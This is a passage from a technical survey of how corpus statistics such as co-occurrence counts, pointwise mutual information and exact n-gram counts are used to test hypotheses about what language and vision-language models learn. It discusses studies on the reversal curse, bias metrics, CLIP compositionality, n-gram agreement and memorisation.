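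$$\mathrm{count}(s,o)=\mathrm{count}(o,s)$$

The count therefore predicts the same accuracy for questions in both directions. But Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, and correctly named the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. To check that this came from the training text, they fine-tuned models on statements about invented people. After learning that a named person had composed a particular piece of music, a model could not name the composer when asked who wrote the piece, and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

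Conditional probability depends on direction, but here it would make the wrong prediction. Nearly every document about Mary Lee Pfeiffer presumably mentions her son, Tom Cruise, while very few documents about him mention her. Conditional probability would therefore predict that GPT-4 can name the son from the mother more easily than the mother from the son, which is the reverse of what it could do.

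A hypothesis about direction needs a count that keeps the order of the names, such as the number of sentences in which the subject comes before the object. This count is still approximate, since "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" and "Cruise is the son of Pfeiffer" have the same order but different wording. The effect can also be partial, as in the experiment with invented cities. After narrative training, the smaller Llama model named the city for a given animal 52.5% of the time, far more often than if it had guessed among the 20 cities. If some of the ten wordings put the animal first, the model was trained in both directions.

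### Co-occurrence early and late in training

Co-occurrence may explain more of a model's behaviour at some stages of training than at others. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed this change in small models trained from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts contain descriptions of the scene as well as speech. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so a model had no built-in reason to connect a book in the scene with the spoken word "book".

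They tested 100 common nouns in sentences that were not in the training text. In one version, the scene contained the matching object, and in the others it contained one of the other 99. For each noun they calculated how much the matching object helped the model to predict the spoken word:

$$G=\text{surprisal with another object}-\text{surprisal with the matching object}$$

For each noun, Wu and colleagues then counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contain both of its forms. At every checkpoint, they measured the share of the variation in *G* between nouns that the logarithm of this count explained.

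In transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative, the explained share rose sharply early in training and then fell, while *G* kept increasing. The models seem to have relied on particular pairs at first and later learned something more general about how scenes relate to speech. Results were similar, though weaker, when photographs replaced the written scenes. In an LSTM, the explained share kept rising but *G* barely increased, so the network apparently learned the co-occurrences but could make little use of them.

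Co-occurrence may still matter despite the decline. A model might learn the most frequent pairs first and the others later. Once it has learned them all, the counts will no longer explain the differences between nouns, even if the model needed to see every pair. The choice of nouns makes this more likely, because each occurred at least 100 times in both forms, so none was truly rare.

Evidence from inside the models gives some support to the more general explanation. In a 12-layer transformer, the researchers identified attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that carried information from the object in the scene to the point just before the spoken word. Switching these heads off late in training raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. The average number of these heads rose from 2.3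 after 5,000 training steps to 6.7 after 20,000. This fits a general mechanism for looking up the object in the scene, but the researchers identified the heads separately for each test sentence, so the averages can't show whether different nouns rely on the same heads.

A study that tests only the final model could therefore find a weak correlation with co-occurrence even if co-occurrence mattered earlier in training. Testing an early checkpoint could instead overstate how much the final model depends on co-occurrence. Chan and colleagues found a similar change in questions about countries, where name frequency predicted the larger models' choices early in training and the countries' true areas predicted them later.

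### Counts as a weak sign of truth

A count that ignores the relation can still help predict whether a sentence is true. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train models to answer factual questions more accurately. In its method, CorVer, a small model extracts a subject, relation and object from each sentence of an answer. CorVer then discards the relation and counts how often the subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in Wikipedia. A sentence receives a reward of −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. A separate, much larger reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

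To test whether the counts indicate correctness, the researchers checked 700 sentences written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Most of the sentences were at least plausible because the model generated them to answer a question. The percentages would be very different for sentences written to mislead.

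The counts also helped in training. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 66.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly after training with both rewards, and 59.6% when Fan and colleagues removed the reward based on counts. CorVer improved all six models on all five sets of questions.

Accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 61.3% when the researchers included the relation in the count. For pairs with a count of at least 20, they added the relation's words to the search and lowered the reward if they found no match. Accuracy probably fell because Wikipedia often expresses a relation in other words, so the stricter search penalised true sentences, but they ran each version only once. Elsahar and colleagues' stricter matching rule lost most of its correct matches in the same way.

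The reward can't correct the mistake that Kang and Choi described. A sentence that calls Toronto the capital of Canada contains two names with a high co-occurrence count, so it would earn the same +0.1 as a true one. CorVer relies on the reward for the final answer to discourage such errors. In one of the CorVer researchers' examples, a sentence about the Philadelphia Flyers beating the Buffalo Sabres earned the full reward although it gave the wrong date for the deciding game.

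CorVer's success is also no evidence about how these models first learned their facts. Its counts come from Wikipedia, not from each model's own training text. CorVer uses them to judge new sentences, while the companion hypothesis is about why a model produced those sentences. For that hypothesis, it also matters whether two names appear together often just because both are common, which you can't tell from a raw count.

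## Pointwise mutual information and association beyond base rates

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of documents that two terms share, *c*(*s*,*o*), with the number *E* that they would share by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(s,o)=\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}=\log_2\frac{c(s,o)}{E},\qquad E=\frac{c(s)\,c(o)}{N}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is suited to testing the hypothesis that a model learned a link between two terms beyond what their separate frequencies would produce. Taken literally, this hypothesis predicts that a model will do equally well on two pairs with the same PMI, even if one pair is famous and the other obscure.

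The formula comes from information theory. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to word pairs to help dictionary makers decide which combinations deserve an entry. In 15 million words of news text, "doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7 bits and "doctor" followed by "with" scored 0.96. As a rough rule, Church and Hanks found pairs above 3 bits interesting. A misleading score does little harm here, because the dictionary maker reads the sentences anyway. It can do more harm as evidence about a language model, because the researcher may never read the sentences it was computed from.

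### What a regression can and can't separate

Rearranging the formula shows how PMI relates to the other counts:

$$\log c(s,o)=\mathrm{PMI}(s,o)+\log c(s)+\log c(o)-\log N$$

Within one corpus, *N* is constant, so any three of the remaining quantities determine the fourth. A regression that includes all four therefore has no unique solution. A researcher could raise the coefficient on PMI by any amount without changing any prediction by adjusting the other three coefficients to compensate.

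The usual remedy is to leave out either PMI or the co-occurrence count. It makes no difference which. Suppose a researcher predicts an outcome *y* from the co-occurrence count and both term frequencies. Substituting the identity gives

$$\begin{aligned}y&=a+b\log c(s,o)+d\log c(s)+e\log c(o)\\&=(a-b\log N)+b\,\mathrm{PMI}(s,o)+(b+d)\log c(s)+(b+e)\log c(o)\end{aligned}$$

PMI has the same coefficient, *b*, as the co-occurrence count. If one study reports that co-occurrence predicts accuracy after controlling for both frequencies, and another reports this for PMI, the two findings are the same. The log conditional probability also has the coefficient *b*, since it is log *c*(*s*,*o*) minus log *c*(*s*).

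The coefficients on the term frequencies do change. If accuracy depends only on how often two names appear together, *d* and *e* are zero in the first version, but both frequencies get the coefficient *b* in the PMI version. A reader might then wrongly conclude that each name's own frequency also improves accuracy.

The first version can separate the hypotheses, because each one implies different values for *d* and *e*:

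| What the outcome depends on | *d*, for the subject's frequency | *e*, for the object's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence count | 0 | 0 |
| PMI | −*b* | −*b* |
| Conditional probability of object given subject | −*b* | 0 |

The PMI hypothesis predicts that, among pairs that appear together in the same number of documents, a model should do *worse* when the names are more common. Real coefficients probably won't match any row exactly, and they will be imprecise because the counts are correlated.

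The identity holds only if all the counts use the same unit and are unaltered. It no longer holds after adding one to the zero counts or sorting the pairs into bins. A study that pools several checkpoints also needs a separate intercept for each checkpoint, since *N* grows during training.

### The base rate in next-token training

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probability of the next token given the text before it, which includes how common that token is in general. The same is true of the conditional probability of an object given a subject:

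$$\log_2 P(o\mid s)=\mathrm{PMI}(s,o)+\log_2 P(o)$$

PMI leaves out the last term, so it can rank answers very differently from a well-trained model. In the invented corpus, France appears in 20,000 of a million documents. Suppose a French village appears in 12 documents, all of which mention France. Its PMI with France is 5.64 bits, higher than the 4.32 for Paris. But 30% of the documents about France mention Paris, and only 0.06% mention the village. Document counts are only a rough guide to next-token probabilities, but a model that fits this text should assign Paris a much higher probability than the village.

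For a single subject, ranking candidate answers by conditional probability gives the same order as ranking them by co-occurrence count. PMI is therefore a poor choice for predicting which answer a model will give. It suits an outcome measure that also removes the base rate, such as

$$\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(o\mid s)-\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(o\mid\text{neutral prompt})$$

The corresponding measure in a language model is how much a prompt about France raises the probability of "Paris" above its level after a prompt that names no country. This comparison should mostly cancel out a general preference for common words, which Chang and Bergen found in models early in training.

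### Rare pairs, zeros and windows

PMI also gives high scores to rare pairs in real text. Church and Hanks list the objects of "drink" in about 4.1 million subject-verb-object combinations from news text. "Martinis" comes first with 12.6 bits from 3 occurrences, while "water" scores 7.2 bits from 43. The formula implies that "martinis" was the object of a verb only three times in the whole collection, each time with "drink". No object of "drink" could score higher than 12.6 bits in this data, and a word that occurred only once, as the object of "drink", would have scored the same. Church and Hanks warned that the measure is unstable for small counts and proposed ignoring pairs that occur five times or fewer, although this list includes some.

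One accidental co-occurrence is enough to produce a high PMI. If two unrelated people each appear in 10 of a million documents, they would be expected to share 0.0001 documents by chance. If a long list of surnames happens to include both, they share one document and their PMI is 13.29 bits, the same as for Arcturus and Boötes, which share 20. If the number of documents containing each name stayed fixed, a second accidental co-occurrence would add one bit to the two people's PMI, while one more shared document would add about 0.0002 bits for France and Paris.

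Such an accident is unlikely for any given pair, but 100,000 names this rare form about 5 billion pairs, and roughly 500,000 of them would share a document by chance. A researcher who picks the pairs with the highest PMI could easily end up studying these accidents.

Church and Hanks treated small counts as a sampling problem because they wanted to learn about English from a sample of it. A count over a model's full training text has no such sampling error, since a count of one means that exactly one training document contains the pair. But the model had 20 times as much opportunity to connect Arcturus with Boötes as to connect the two surnames, and PMI does not reflect this difference.

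Pairs that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity, so a researcher who wants to keep them has to adjust the formula.

A count of zero may also be weak evidence. Church and Hanks consider two words that each occur about 10 times per million words. In their corpus of 44 million words, one would directly follow the other about 0.004 times by chance, so a zero is expected. In the 3.1 trillion tokens of Dolma, the expected count would be about 310, and a zero would be strong evidence that the pair occurs less often than chance predicts. For names that occur only a few hundred times in total, a zero is weak evidence even in Dolma.

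The score also depends on the counting window. Church and Hanks counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words, which gives the second word four possible positions. The formula's chance rate covers only one position, so it is four times too low and the scores are 2 bits too high. Correcting this lowers the score for "a" followed by "doctors" from 0.96 to −1.04, which means the pair occurs less often than chance rather than more often. Widening the window also favours words that belong to the same topic over fixed phrases such as "bread and butter".

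### Variants of PMI

Researchers often adjust PMI to avoid these problems. Three common adjustments are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{positive PMI}&=\max(0,\mathrm{PMI})\\[2pt]\text{normalised PMI}&=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}}{-\log_2P(s,o)}\\[2pt]\text{smoothed PMI}&=\log_2\frac{c(s,o)+k}{E+k}\end{aligned}$$

The smoothed version here is one of several, and *k* is a constant that the researcher chooses. The table uses *k* = 1.

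| Pair | Documents with both | PMI | Normalised PMI | Smoothed PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 6,000 | 4.32 | 0.59 | 4.32 |
| France, Rome | 400 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Arcturus, Boötes | 20 | 13.29 | 0.85 | 4.39 |
| Two rare surnames, one accident | 1 | 13.29 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two rare surnames, no accident | 0 | −∞ | −1 | 0.00 |

Positive PMI changes only the last row, where the score becomes zero. It treats a pair that occurs together less often than chance as if it occurred exactly as often as chance, so it can test only for attraction between terms, not whether a model learned that two words rarely go together. The accidental pair still scores 13.29.

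Normalised PMI runs from −1, for terms that never occur together, to 1, for terms that never occur apart. It suits claims about how exclusively two terms are linked. It ranks the accidental pairing below Arcturus and Boötes but still above France and Paris.

Smoothing has the largest effect on rare pairs. Arcturus and Boötes end up level with France and Paris, and the accidental pair falls to 1 bit. But smoothed PMI tests the combined hypothesis that a model needs both an association beyond chance and enough examples of it. Choosing *k* means assuming how many examples are enough, so a researcher should report results for several values. Adding one to the co-occurrence count alone would be a mistake, because two rare surnames that never co-occur would then score 13.29.

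### From PMI to the geometry of word representations

There is a theoretical reason to expect PMI to matter inside some models. A static word embedding gives each word one vector (a list of numbers), whatever the context. Word2vec, a popular method for producing embeddings, adjusts the vectors so that words that often appear near each other have a high inner product (a measure of how well two vectors line up). Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the vectors have enough entries, the inner products that best satisfy word2vec's training objective differ from the words' PMI only by a constant. Real vectors have far fewer entries and can only approximate these values.

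Embeddings and counts can differ in their gender associations. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found that word2vec strengthened the gender association of words that were already stereotyped, but did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the training text.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used a related statistic to explain why language models represent the months of the year as a circle. With *r* as the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences, their statistic is

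$$M=\frac{2(r-1)}{r+1}\approx\ln r$$

*M* approximates PMI (here in natural logarithms) well near independence. For *r* = 2, *M* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. The approximation is poor for strongly associated names such as France and Paris, where *r* is 20, *M* is 1.81 and PMI is 3.00. Since *M* can't exceed 2, a rare pair can't dominate the results as it can with PMI.

The researchers counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They found that the value of *M* for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are, so January and March score about the same as June and August. They proved that, in word embeddings, a pattern like this produces waves. The slowest wave goes through one cycle a year, and gives month number *m* a position proportional to

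$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

These 12 points lie on a circle. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia had both shapes, and so did the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The curve for years has small kinks around the two world wars, where Wikipedia covers particular years unusually heavily.

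Karkada and colleagues then set *M* to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

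PMI is seriously limited as a test of what a model learned, because a PMI of zero doesn't rule out that the model has linked two terms. It is only evidence against the link having come from the terms appearing together. The months appeared together no more often than chance would predict, but the embeddings still captured how they relate through the context words they share.

The evidence for full language models is less direct, because the researchers didn't retrain Gemma without the month pairs and they counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia, not in Gemma's training text. Gemma can also use context in a way that static embeddings can't. "May" was out of place on the circle when it appeared alone, probably because of its other meaning, but the distortion faded when it followed "The month of the year is".

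### Unusual combinations in images

PMI is useful for testing hypotheses about combinations of things that are common separately. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) tested whether CLIP has trouble recognising a familiar object beside an unexpected one. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and it classifies an image by choosing the label whose caption, such as "a photo of a broom", matches best.

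The researchers calculated PMI for pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. They kept 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times. They then chose 200,000 pairs, including some that never share a caption, and used an image generator to make a picture of each pair. One word in each pair named an object that CLIP had to recognise. They also ran the test on real photographs by pasting in a small picture of a second object. They tested LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, on questions about pictures, and averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each question and answer.

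| Test | Correlation of accuracy with PMI | Accuracy gap between top and bottom 5% by PMI |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated images | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, edited photographs | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA, questions about text in images | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, other open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 points |

The accuracy gaps are more informative than the correlations. CLIP is either right or wrong about each image, and a 14-point gap between the PMI extremes leaves most of that variation unexplained. A correlation of 0.97 must therefore come from averages over groups of images. It shows that average accuracy rises steadily with PMI, but PMI would be a poor predictor of whether CLIP is right about any one image.

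An image generator is also trained on captioned images, so it might draw a muffin badly when the muffin has to sit on a rifle, which could explain the lower accuracy. The edited photographs address this possibility because their main object is real, and accuracy still falls when the pasted object rarely shares a caption with it. However, the pasted objects differ in other ways, and some may be more distracting than others.

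Qu and Xie argue that their result is separate from CLIP's known weakness on rare objects, because PMI already adjusts for the frequency of each word. But PMI subtracts the logarithms of both frequencies with a fixed weight, so what remains can still correlate with either one. Including both word frequencies in a regression would test this better.

They smoothed the counts by adding 1 for each pair and 10,000 for each word. As a result, among pairs that never share a caption, those with the most common words score lowest. If accuracy is also low for those pairs, rare words are unlikely to be the cause. They also divided by the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of captions, which shifts every score by about the same amount. This doesn't affect the correlations, but it means that a negative score doesn't show that a pair is less common than chance. All their examples score between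 −16 and −24, even breakfast with banana.

Further training on edited photographs reduced the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1. It made almost no difference on the generated images, so CLIP had probably learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual combinations in general. Using larger versions of CLIP reduced the gap on generated images only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

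LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of what the picture shows. But the correlation they report, 0.77, covers only questions whose correct answer was "yes". Questions whose correct answer is "no" would be a better test, because the bias should then make LLaVA less accurate as PMI rises.

### Gender bias scores

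The choice between PMI and another measure of association can change a conclusion about the text itself. Researchers often measure gender bias in a corpus by how much more strongly a word is associated with female words than with male ones. Many of them train embeddings on the corpus and compare the angles between vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed using the difference between two PMI scores instead. For a word *C*, female words *A* and male words *B*,

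$$\mathrm{PMI}(A,C)-\mathrm{PMI}(B,C)=\ln\frac{P(C\mid A)}{P(C\mid B)}$$

The base rate of *C* cancels out, which makes the score easy to interpret. In Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, so it was 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

The score also has an approximate margin of error that depends mainly on the two co-occurrence counts:

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{c(A,C)}+\frac{1}{c(B,C)}}$$

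If a word appears 300 times near female words and 100 times near male ones, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.25 in each direction. With counts of 3 and 1, the score is the same but the factor is nearly 10, so we can't tell from the data whether the word is more strongly associated with female or male words.

The measures seem interchangeable on a common test. Valentini and colleagues compared the scores for occupations with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for each of two embedding methods, word2vec's skip-gram and GloVe.

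The PMI and embedding scores disagree about common words. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that both embedding methods tend to show a male bias in frequent words. The embedding scores still depended on frequency after the Wikipedia text was shuffled, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys its context, so the methods were detecting a bias that couldn't be there. The PMI score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male.

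PMI captures only whether two words appear near each other. Embeddings also capture indirect links between words that appear near the same other words, as the experiment with the months showed, so PMI can't replace them for testing a hypothesis about those links.

### Choosing the text for the base rate

How far an association exceeds chance depends on which documents a researcher counts as the background. Across the invented corpus of one million documents, Arcturus and Boötes have a PMI of 13.29 bits. Suppose 500 of those documents are about astronomy, and only they mention either name. Within those 500, the PMI is only 2.32 bits. The full-corpus score mostly reflects that both names belong to astronomy. The lower score comes closer to measuring the association between these two names in particular, and is more relevant to whether a model can match a star with the right constellation.

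The background also matters when a researcher compares a model's output with its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the gender ratio for various occupations in LAION's training images with the ratio in images generated by Stable Diffusion. The model at first seemed to exaggerate the training data's gender imbalance considerably, but the training captions often stated the person's gender and the researchers' prompts did not.

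An example with invented numbers shows how this can create a false effect. Suppose 1,000 training captions mention an engineer. Of these, 600 state the person's gender, and half of their images show women. The other 400 just say "engineer", and 40 of their images (10%) show women. Women then make up 34% of all the engineers. If the prompt "a photo of an engineer" produces women 10% of the time, the model has exactly matched the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't state gender, but it seems to have made the imbalance much worse when compared with all 1,000 images.

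When Seshadri and colleagues accounted for such differences between captions and prompts, the apparent amplification fell drastically.

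## Exact n-gram counts as tests of local prediction and memorisation

Co-occurrence counts and PMI ignore word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute the same pairs. An n-gram count includes only the places where the same *n* tokens occur in the same order. Researchers use it to test two learning hypotheses that are easy to confuse:

- Local prediction: the model predicts the next token as a table of short contexts would, mainly from the last few tokens.
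- Memorisation: the model reproduces a particular string because that string was in its training text.

A model can show local prediction or memorisation without the other. A model that had learned only which word tends to follow which would match a table of word pairs perfectly, but it would almost never reproduce a whole paragraph. A model that recites a poem may differ from the table's predictions at every unusual word. To test local prediction, a researcher compares counts for many short contexts with the model's probabilities on new text. To test memorisation, the researcher counts how often one long string occurs in the corpus and checks whether the model can continue it.

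### From counts to next-token probabilities

An n-gram model is a language model without a neural network. It estimates the probability of a token as the share of the context's occurrences that this token follows:

$$P_n(w_i\mid w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1})=\frac{\mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1}\,w_i)}{\mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1})}$$

Suppose the text to continue is "by far the brightest star in Boötes is", and each word is one token. The invented corpus might contain these counts:

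| Context | Occurrences | Followed by "Arcturus" | Probability of "Arcturus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 5,000,000 | 30 | 0.000006 |
| Boötes is | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| in Boötes is | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| the brightest star in Boötes is | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| far the brightest star in Boötes is | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A longer context is more informative, but a long enough one won't appear in the corpus. The usual remedy is to back off, dropping the earliest token and trying again. Ordinarily, the n-gram model backs off separately for each candidate until that candidate has a count above zero. "Arcturus" would get its probability from the six-word context, while "visible" would get its probability from "is" alone if it never follows "Boötes is" in this corpus. Probabilities from different contexts don't add up to one, so they need a further adjustment.

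*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rule. It finds the longest final stretch of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and takes every candidate's probability from the counts of what follows that stretch. "Visible" then gets zero, and the probabilities add up to one without adjustment. The context can also be any length. Earlier n-gram models mostly stopped at five tokens because the tables grow quickly, and a five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. Infini-gram instead keeps a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts at each one, so the occurrences of any string are next to each other. On a corpus of that size, it can count a string in under 20 milliseconds on average.

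The researchers tested infini-gram on held-out text from the Pile, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with it. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. Infini-gram was right for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching context was at least 15 tokens long, infini-gram was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that the text had already begun, but poor at predicting tokens that required factual recall, such as the first token of a name. This is probably because the longest match often doesn't reach back to the words that show what the sentence is about.

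Infini-gram and neural models also succeed on different tokens. When Llama 2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, infini-gram still predicted more than 20% of these tokens correctly. A neural model that made its predictions by finding the longest match should have predicted those tokens too. But the Llama 2 models were trained on different text from the text infini-gram searched, so this comparison isn't conclusive about how they use their own training data.

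### Choosing a rule after seeing the prediction

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested the local prediction hypothesis on two models for which he could count every n-gram in the training text. One was a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia.

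Nguyen allowed more than plain n-grams. A rule could use up to seven tokens of context, and it could keep each token, drop it, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up what follows exactly those three words, while another looks up what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". This gives several hundred rules. For every token in a set of new texts, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. He then measured how often that rule and the model had the same most likely next token. He called this top-1 accuracy, although it measures agreement with the model rather than with the text.

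| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule that backs off to the longest match | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best choice of context length | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best choice, with tokens dropped as well | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best choice among all rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The top row is a better test of the hypothesis than the often-quoted figures of 79% and 68%, because it uses a fixed rule that makes its prediction before anyone looks at the model's. The quoted figures come from picking the best rule after seeing the model's prediction, so the chosen rule can't be used to predict the model's output in advance. The first two rows have the same maximum context length, but the second also allows a shorter context to be chosen in hindsight. That change alone adds about nine points on both datasets.

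Nguyen calls his result a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation, because explaining them would require saying in advance which rule applies and why. He notes that a trivial set of rules, with one rule for each token in the vocabulary that gives it a probability of 1, would always match the model's top token. His own rules do more than this, because they also bring the whole distribution closer to the model's. On TinyStories, the average distance between the two, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, fell from 0.47 for the fixed rule to 0.27 for the best one, which is still sizeable. It would help to know how well several hundred rules can match predictions that have nothing to do with n-grams, such as a person's guesses at the next word.

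A further experiment helps predict when a rule will fit. Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders. When the models made similar predictions, those predictions tended to be close to some n-gram rule, even if the context was rare. When their predictions differed, no single rule could fit them all. A context's count was a weaker guide, since predictions differed for some fairly common contexts and were similar for some that occurred only once.

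Agreement with n-gram counts also doesn't show that the network contains anything like a table of them. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, by Svete and Cotterell, proved that a transformer can encode any n-gram model. But *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers trained on text from n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities learned those models less well than simple counting methods did. Showing how a network makes its predictions requires looking inside it. For pairs of tokens, researchers have found small circuits in the Pythia models that predict the next token from the current one alone.

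### Explained variance and what it leaves out

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, fixed their predictors in advance. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two alternatives to the transformer. The test set was a large sample of words in web sentences that did not occur in any of the models' training text. For each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to the probability that the model gave each word *w* in its context *c*:

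$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w\mid c)\approx a+b_1\log P_1(w)+b_2\log P_5(w\mid c)+b_3\,\mathrm{sim}(w,c)$$

Here *P*₁ is the word's share of the corpus, *P*₅ is its five-word n-gram probability with backing off, and sim is the similarity between the word's embedding and the average embedding of the words before it. The share of variance explained is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{\text{variance of }\log p_{\text{model}}}$$

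The fit was best early in training, when the models still relied mainly on word frequency, a stage Chang and Bergen had described. The three predictors then explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share later fell sharply and levelled off. It was at least 50% for every model throughout training, except in the first few dozen steps (the first 128 for the smallest model). The weight on five-word probability rose as the weight on frequency fell. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than their five-word contexts justified.

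This is better evidence for local prediction than Nguyen's 79%, because the same three weights have to fit tens of thousands of words. The fit was almost the same on words held out of the regression.

It is less clear what text the models learned the regularities from. Michaelov and colleagues also ran the regressions with counts from the wrong corpus, using OpenWebText for models trained on the Pile and vice versa, and the fit hardly changed. Any large collection of English seems to work for predicting ordinary words. The result is therefore robust to the choice of corpus, but the fit can't support a claim about particular strings in one model's training text.

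A regression can explain a high share of the variance in a language model's log probabilities and still miss almost everything that people care about in the model. Suppose the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits. If the regression explains 98% of the variance, its typical error is 0.57 bits, or a factor of about 1.5 in the probability. If it explains 50%, the typical error is 2.8 bits, or a factor of about 7. Suppose also that one model gives Ottawa a probability of 0.3 as the capital of Canada and Toronto 0.1, and a second model reverses the two. The second model is wrong about Canada, but it differs from the first by only 1.6 bits on each word, which is less than the typical error at 50%. Even at 98%, a few such words among tens of thousands would barely affect the total variance, most of which comes from the large gap between common words and rare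 ones.

The problem is even worse in this study because the test sentences contain no capital letters after the first word. This excludes nearly every name, so the regression covers very few of the facts about people and places discussed in earlier sections.

The unexplained part grew most in the largest models, late in training, when they already outperformed the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' predictions reflect more complex cues by then. That seems right, though the study didn't identify the cues, and some could be simple ones the regression left out, such as contexts longer than five words. The explained part also has more than one possible explanation, because five-word probabilities predict English fairly well, and any model that predicts English well will correlate with them, however it makes its predictions.

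### Duplicates and extraction

To test whether a model memorised a string, researchers usually give it the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues with exactly the tokens that came next. They have the model choose the most probable token at every step, so that its output doesn't depend on random sampling. The corpus statistic that fits this hypothesis is how many times the string appears in the training text.

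The standard early study is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022). It found that the share of strings a model could reproduce rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of three quantities: the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model, and the length of the prompt. Each doubling of the number of copies therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The effect of model size was also clear in other families of models, but the effect of duplicates was less consistent because of peculiarities of the training sets. Since longer prompts elicit more memorised strings, a model that fails to reproduce a string after a short prompt may still have memorised it.

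A string such as "1, 2, 3, 4" can also be easy to continue without any memory of it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) therefore sorted memorised strings into types. One type, reconstruction, covers text that repeats or counts upwards according to a template, and it barely increased with model size. Another, recollection, covers rarer strings that no simple pattern can produce. It rose from 4.5% of the memorised strings for a model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% for one with 12 billion. The number of copies is therefore a poorer guide to what a large model can reproduce than to what a small one can.

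Much of the text that models reproduce is boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training documents of a small OLMo-2 model for strings the model could complete and found many, especially software licences and similar text. Averages over all memorised strings mostly reflect such text, so they may reveal little about whether a model can reproduce a novel or a private letter.

### How much of a model's text is new

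The extraction test starts from training text, but researchers can also start from a model's output and search for it in the corpus. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) did this in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searching the 334 billion tokens of the Pile for text generated by the Pythia models. Their measure, n-novelty, is the share of *n*-token strings in a text that do not occur in the training corpus.

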